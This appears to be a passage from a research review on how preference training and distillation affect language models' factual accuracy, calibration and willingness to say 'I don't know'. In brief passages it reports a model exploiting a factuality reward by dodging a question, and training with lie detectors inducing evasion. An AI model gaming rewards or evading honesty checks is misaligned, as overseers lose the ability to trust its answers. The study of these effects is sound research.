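According to Tian and colleagues' description of their data, Llama 1 wrote all the answers used to train Llama 2. Llama 2 still improved by 19 points on biographies when trained on pairs of these answers ranked by FActScore. The answers probably contained few facts that were new to Llama 2, since Llama 1 was its predecessor. SFT on all of the answers had also made them more probable under Llama 2 before it was trained on the pairs. This suggests that pairs can come from another model with similar knowledge, though there was no comparison with pairs that Llama 2 had written itself.

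The same kind of pair raised accuracy by only 3.7 points in the *FLAME* experiment with the smaller model. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues' test included obscure people. A model with little information about someone has few reliable claims to draw on.

### When the rejected answer is also foreign

Many developers take both answers in a preference pair from a public dataset, so the model may be unlikely to write either one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that lowering the probability of an already improbable answer has a side effect they call squeezing.

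A model picks its next token by giving each option a score and turning the scores into probabilities. When training pushes down token $r$ with step size $\eta$, the score $z_i$ of each token changes by

$$\delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i = r]\big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is that token's current probability. Every other token's score rises in proportion to how probable the token already was, so the favourite gains the most.

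Suppose that the model gives Graz a 50% chance of being Varnholt's birthplace, Vienna 30%, Linz 19% and Salzburg 1%. One large step, with $\eta = 1$, has these effects:

| Town | Before | After pushing down Salzburg | After pushing down Graz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 50% | 56% | 32% |
| Vienna | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Linz | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| Salzburg | 1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of Salzburg, which the model would hardly ever have said, makes the model more confident in Graz, even though it has gained no evidence for Graz over Vienna or Linz. If its probabilities were calibrated before, they no longer are, and it would guess more consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Lowering the probability of Graz, the model's most likely answer, instead spreads probability over the other towns.

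Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect by training models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on two public collections of preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, as did rephrasings of each. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. So most of the lost probability had gone to tokens that were already the most likely, whether or not they made a good answer.

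This could be one reason Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model was less well calibrated after DPO than after SFT alone (section 2). But Ren and Sutherland measured probabilities and general quality rather than factual accuracy, so the connection is a conjecture.

Their remedy was to make the rejected answers more probable by running SFT on both answers in each pair before DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the standard approach, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude 60%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that sampling pairs from the model should have a similar benefit, because a model's own samples are seldom very improbable.

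Later papers also trace squeezing to the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it when the model can already tell that the rejected answer is worse (an "easy negative"). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a change to the training algorithm that dampens the effect. Removing the downward push on rejected answers altogether might be unwise, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

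However, squeezing does not explain the harm from *FLAME*'s looked-up pairs. Only the preferred biographies in those pairs were foreign to the model. The rejected ones were its own, so training pushed down fairly probable answers.

A second drawback of foreign rejected answers is that they may not contain the mistakes the model tends to make. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that in models that describe images, the most common false descriptions remained highly probable after training on foreign pairs, while pairs from the model's own samples suppressed them directly. Similarly, if a model tends to say that Varnholt was born in Graz, training it to reject someone else's answer of Salzburg would do little to stop that mistake.

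### Old samples and fresh ones

A model's own samples become off-policy as it trains (section 8). *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when drawing new samples helps. In one task, the shortest answers earned the highest reward, but the original model rarely gave very short ones. Sampling from more recent versions of the model led to faster progress and better results. In another task, answers of average length earned the most, and fresh sampling made little difference.

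Like the very short answer, "I don't know" may deserve the highest reward, but a model that seldom admits ignorance is unlikely to produce it. Fresh samples should then help, because each time the model becomes slightly more likely to say it, the next round has more such answers to reward. This is an extrapolation, since Tajwar and colleagues measured reward, not honesty.

They also found that using a model's own samples does not guarantee that the preferred answers become more probable. In a simplified problem where both answers came from the reference model, the preferred answers became more probable with few prompts but less probable with many. The lost probability went to other answers, which could be better or worse than either one in the pair.

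With real language models, the outcome depended on the model and the data. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters became less likely to give either answer in a pair. A Mistral model with seven billion became more likely to give the preferred answers, even though other models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written both answers in each pair. Tajwar and colleagues think this happened because the larger model had more capacity and the answers in each pair differed more clearly. DPO can therefore work as intended on pairs written by other models. Whether this is good for honesty depends on whether the preferred answers contain facts the model lacks.

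Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested fixed and fresh samples on factual questions. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and taught it to reason before answering. One version then learned from 3,700 fixed pairs that the original model had written, with the more accurate answer preferred. They paired only answers of similar length, so that the model would not simply learn to write less. Other versions learned by reinforcement learning from fresh samples. These are averages over six tests:

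| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then fixed pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then fresh samples, rewarded for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then fresh samples, rewarded for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fixed pairs made the model almost as accurate as fresh samples did. The last version's main advantage was that the AI judge rated its answers as more useful to people, and most of that gain came from the additional reward for relevance. A single batch of the model's own answers may therefore be enough for factual accuracy.

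### Judges that prefer detail

Pairs from a model's own samples can still teach it to guess if the judge scores guesses highly. In the 70-billion-parameter experiment, the pairs for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0 and made the biographies 22% longer, although the model had written every answer. The judge was the same model after SFT, and its instructions were to give the fifth and last point only to answers "reflecting expert knowledge". A model with no information about a person cannot distinguish expert knowledge about them from invention. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained on these pairs wrote a detailed biography with many errors, whereas the model trained with the full method wrote a shorter one.

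One response is to correct pairs whose preferred answer is the less factual one, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) does using labels for whether each answer is factual. But fact-checkers also make mistakes. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their program found, the rank correlation with human annotations was only 0.34.

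A judge that scores only whether claims are true can also reward answers that avoid the question. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They count this as exploiting the reward. The answer is unhelpful but fairly honest, because the model acknowledged a gap and then stated facts it had learned.

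Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that on-policy training does not always produce a more honest model than off-policy training when the judge relies on an imperfect lie detector.

### Answers the model never gives

Preference training on a model's own samples, like reinforcement learning (section 2), cannot reward an "I don't know" that the model never produces. If a model declines to answer a question once in a thousand attempts, ten samples have about a 1% chance of including a refusal.

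Even when a refusal does appear, the scoring may work against it. FActScore has no value for an answer without claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid dividing by zero with the score

$$\frac{F}{T+1},$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. "Varnholt studied mosses" earns 1/2, and adding a wrong year of death lowers this to 1/3, so the model has a reason to leave out the year. But "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. For someone about whom the model can recall nothing, this is another reward that favours guessing (section 5).

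Developers can write preferred answers themselves when the model's samples lack them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that use software tools, makes an honest abstention the preferred answer whenever the tools needed for a task are missing. The model may be very unlikely to produce this answer, but the answer contains no claims unknown to the model (section 2).

A model may also decline to answer far more often after a preference stage than before it. Becker and colleagues tested three published versions of OLMo 3 Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training. They asked each version questions about 500 people and the 500 subjects in WildHalu.

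| Stage | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

On biographies, the share of supported claims rose by 15 points after DPO and by another 6 after reinforcement learning. Each stage brought new data and more training as well as a new method, so comparing the versions is not a controlled test of preference training. No two versions differed only in whether their preference pairs came from the model's own samples.

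Refusals also changed which people each version wrote about. The biography figures imply that the SFT version made about 9 true and 21 false claims per answer, and the DPO version about 17 true and 21 false. The DPO version may have become better at recalling facts, or it may have declined to write about obscure people and written more about familiar ones. The WildHalu results favour the second explanation, because refusals remained rare there and the share of supported claims hardly changed from stage to stage.

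## Does copying a stronger model make a weaker one overconfident?

In distillation, developers train a weaker model (the student) on targets from a stronger model (the teacher) instead of from people, and many now do this. Distillation can make the student overconfident, but the risk depends on what the student copies. From the teacher's written answers it mostly learns tone, while from the teacher's probabilities it can also learn some of the teacher's uncertainty.

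### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's and rated about 70% of them as equal or better.

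Scores on Natural Questions (section 7) were much less flattering. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompt | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, a student answered a question about two learning algorithms with the same kind of introduction and list as ChatGPT, but all of its claims were wrong.

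Gudibande and colleagues concluded, in line with Goldberg's prediction, that developers may want to avoid adding new knowledge in fine-tuning. The drop in scores is weak support for this, because the benchmark requires short answers that match exactly, and the researchers suspected that the conversational training data clashed with this format. The last row of the table also counts against a simple version of the warning, because ChatGPT's 6,000 short answers probably included facts that were new to the students. The result on tone is more relevant to honesty, since the students' answers sounded as sure as ChatGPT's but were right far less often.

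Developers now copy more than finished answers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have released small models trained on the long reasoning of larger ones. Many teacher models are now open, so a student can learn from their probabilities, which ChatGPT's interface did not show in 2023. Training runs can also be far larger. One study below used 60 billion tokens, 400 times as many as the largest ChatGPT copy.

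### Three ways to copy a teacher

The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's written answers. Another takes a fixed text and, at every position, moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. He, Li and Chen (2026), in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, write the score as

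$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less probable.

| What the student copies | Text distance | Knowledge distance |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Remains, because the teacher chose the words | Remains |
| Probabilities on fixed text | Remains, because the student did not write the text | Remains, but the target also shows the teacher's doubt |
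| Scores on its own answers | Closed | Remains in the scores |

None of these methods creates an information gap if both models receive the same prompt. That is the main difference from the self-distillation in section 4, where the teacher also received a solution.

Training a student on its own outputs does not by itself protect honesty. Suppose a student asked for Varnholt's birthplace says "Graz" 40% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. A teacher that knows the answer gives "Graz" 97% and "I don't know" 1%. If we treat each answer as a single token and score it by the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, "Graz" scores $\log(0.97/0.40) \approx 0.9$ and "I don't know" scores $\log(0.01/0.20) \approx -3.0$. Training therefore discourages the student from admitting ignorance, even though the student wrote that answer itself and was right to give it. The student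 may learn this birthplace, but it also practises answering questions that it cannot answer.

### Copying a teacher's reasoning

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares five student models, trained only on reasoning from stronger models, with the models they started from. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual recall, but SimpleQA is much harder.

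| Starting model | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

All five students lost accuracy, by 0.4 to 9.6 points averaged over the two tests. A lower score could mean more refusals rather than more false answers. But Yao and colleagues also found that the probabilities these students gave their answers predicted less well whether the answers were right. A probe of the students' internal activity recovered less information about uncertainty too, so they may have lost part of the signal they would use to decide when to decline.

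Training without a teacher can also cause this harm. Three models trained only by reinforcement learning, on their own samples, lost accuracy on TriviaQA, one of them by 30 points. All four models that had SFT on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning improved on both tests, so the damage from copied reasoning seems avoidable. However, these were finished models whose training differed in many other ways.

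*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had higher error rates on three hallucination tests. In a sample of 200 cases from one test, most errors came from wrong reasoning steps.

One possible reason is that a teacher often recalls related facts before answering, and a student that copies this step without knowing the facts has to invent them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that on SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces whose facts were all true ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with an invented fact. A gap remained between attempts at the same question, so differences in question difficulty do not fully explain it. The experiment did not compare students with and without a teacher, so its link to distillation is a conjecture.

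Reasoning models can also recognise that something does not exist and still make up details about it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning models abstained more often than other models when asked directly whether the thing existed, but made up details more often when asked other kinds of question. It is not clear that longer reasoning caused this, since gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. These results cover reasoning models in general, not specifically those trained to copy stronger models.

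### Copied checks and claims of tool use

A student can also learn when to start checking an answer without learning how to carry out the check. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) altered teachers so that their students would fail, to protect commercial models from copying. Some of the failing students reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. Because these teachers were designed to mislead, students of ordinary teachers may make this mistake less often.

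False claims of tool use could arise in the same way as the false claims of checking in section 8. If the teacher has a search engine and the student does not, the student lacks information the teacher used, and it could learn to open its answers with "I searched the archive" and then guess.

None of the studies in this section counted how often students claim to have searched when they had not. A simple test would be to train one student on a teacher's answers as written and another on the same answers with the sentences about searching removed, then ask both factual questions without giving them tools. Any difference in how often they reported a search would come from those sentences.

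### What a teacher's probabilities pass on

When a student learns from probabilities, a teacher's doubt can slow down the learning of facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained students with one billion parameters using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S).$$

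The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, the second moves the student's distribution $p_S$ towards the teacher's $p_T$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. For students trained from scratch, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training, distillation improved reasoning in a student already trained on four trillion tokens but gave lower factual recall than ordinary training.

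The student had already learned most of the facts about which the teacher was confident. By the end of pre-training it knew 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. For these remaining facts, the teacher weakens the lesson. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ now stand for the two models' probabilities for the correct token, the push on that token is proportional to

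$$(1-p_S) - \alpha\,(1-p_T).$$

Suppose the text gives Varnholt's year of death as 1931, the student assigns that year a probability of 1%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The push toward 1931 is 97% as strong as in ordinary training if the teacher assigns it 95%, but only 51% as strong if the teacher assigns it 3%. He, Yen and colleagues likewise measured about half the ordinary push on the facts the teacher was least certain about.

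The student is picking up the teacher's uncertainty along with its knowledge, so this slower learning is not a loss of honesty. To address the slowdown, the researchers copied the teacher only at positions where it was confident and used the ordinary loss elsewhere. With a seven-billion-parameter teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one point.

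Even a weak teacher's probabilities can help a student learn. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pre-trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and found that most of the teachers they tried improved it. One teacher with less than half as many parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's test scores by 1.3% on average, possibly because a teacher's probabilities show how plausible the alternative next tokens are, while ordinary text shows only one next token.

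But a stronger teacher sometimes helped less. With teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's test scores rose by 4.3% on average when the teacher was its own size and by 2.8% when the teacher was almost five times larger.

Much of a teacher's doubt can disappear when the student sees only one sampled answer per question. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained small students on a GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions. The students' answers varied less from one attempt to the next than the teacher's did. The proposed remedy is to train on $k$ sampled answers to each question:

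$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_S\big(y^{(i)} \mid x\big).$$

With five answers instead of one, the students' average similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353. But this loss has the same expected value for every $k$. Over enough similar questions, single answers would also show how often the teacher gives each answer, so the narrowing probably comes from overfitting a small dataset.

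The evidence for narrowing is also mixed. In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, 20 students gave slightly more varied answers than their teacher. Both experiments used very small models and measured variation in whole answers, which includes wording as well as facts.

### How reliable are a teacher's scores?

On-policy distillation has a theoretical advantage when the teacher makes occasional random slips. If a teacher slips in 1% of steps, only about 0.7% of its 500-step answers contain no slip, so a student trained on written answers sees very few error-free examples. When the teacher scores the student's own steps instead, its scores can still favour the right step nearly every time. The number of written answers a student needs to match an error-free version of the teacher may grow exponentially with answer length, while the number needed with on-policy scoring can grow polynomially.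 This advantage applies only to random slips. If the teacher consistently gives Vienna as Varnholt's birthplace and is wrong, its scores will teach the student the same mistake.

Teachers often score wrong answers above right ones. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student had written to the same question. An eight-billion-parameter teacher favoured the wrong answer for 36% to 39% of mathematics problems and for 60% of questions in SuperGPQA, a difficult general-knowledge exam. A 32-billion-parameter teacher favoured it for 66% of the exam questions. Each score is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so differences in length may partly explain these results.

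A teacher's scores are especially unstable on words that express doubt. He, Li and Chen kept a student's answer fixed and changed what its teacher saw beforehand. When they showed the teacher a correct solution, its probability for the word "maybe" shifted noticeably in 97% of cases, typically by a factor of about 1.8. Its probability for "wait" shifted noticeably in 90% of cases, but for most digits the figure was below 10%. Many of these shifts had little to do with knowledge, because a wrong final answer usually moved the teacher's scores in the same direction as the right one. Training only on the part of the score that went beyond such shifts improved the students' mathematics. The results suggest that a teacher's scores are a poor guide to when a student should hedge, though the experiment did not test the students' calibration.

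### The knowledge gap and the teacher's overconfidence

A student could be overconfident because it knows less than its teacher or because the teacher was overconfident to begin with. Let $c$ be a model's average confidence and $a$ its accuracy, with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. Then

$$c_S - a_S = (c_T - a_T) + (a_T - a_S) + (c_S - c_T).$$

The terms on the right are the teacher's overconfidence, the gap in accuracy, and the difference between the two models' confidence. Suppose a teacher answers correctly for 90% of botanists and states 90% confidence, while its student answers correctly for 30%. If the student copies the teacher's stated confidence, it is overconfident by 60 points even though the teacher is perfectly calibrated. If the teacher instead states 99% confidence, the student's overconfidence rises to 69 points, of which the teacher's overconfidence accounts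 for only nine.

In practice, teacher models are rarely perfectly calibrated. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that almost all the current models they tested on science questions were overconfident. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning teaches such models to guess and that distillation passes this tendency on to students. They base this on an experiment in which students of teachers they had altered gave fluent but false answers.

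Better evidence comes from *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions. One student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the options. Another, which learned from a small classifier that read the teacher's internal activity, was much better calibrated.

| Source of the targets | Source's confidence | Source's accuracy | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy |
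|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 74.5% | 44.7% | 48% | 26.6% |
| Classifier | 52% | 50.3% | 35.5% | 29.4% |

Both students were about 20 points less accurate than their source, but the first was overconfident by 21 points and the second by only 6. The knowledge gap cannot explain this difference, because it was slightly larger for the second student, so much of the first student's overconfidence probably came from its teacher. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier was also more accurate than the teacher's probabilities and must have favoured different options on some questions.

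*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) avoids that problem by softening the probabilities of a teacher that classifies images, without changing their order. A common setting, for example, turns 95%, 3% and 2% into about 76%, 13% and 11%. The teacher still picks the same answers, so its knowledge is unchanged, yet its students became more accurate and better calibrated. Classifying images is very different from recalling facts about botanists, but together these results make it unlikely that the knowledge gap is the only cause.

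For factual answers, an experiment could vary the two causes separately:

1. Have a teacher write about obscure people, and test which of its claims the student already knows.
2. Make two versions of each answer with the same claims. One states everything flatly, and the other expresses as much doubt about each claim as the teacher's accuracy justifies.
3. From each version, make one training set with all the claims and one with only those the student knows. Keep the share of false claims and the length of the answers the same in all four sets.
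4. Train a copy of the student on each set. Then ask all four copies about other people, including some they know nothing about, and let them decline.

If the knowledge gap causes the overconfidence, removing the unknown claims will reduce it in both versions, and the teacher's hedges will make little difference. If the teacher's overconfidence is the cause, the hedged answers will help even when they include claims the student does not know. A fifth copy could train on all the claims, with hedges that match the student's own accuracy instead of the teacher's. If that copy stayed calibrated on new people, a weaker model could learn a stronger one's facts without learning to sound as sure.
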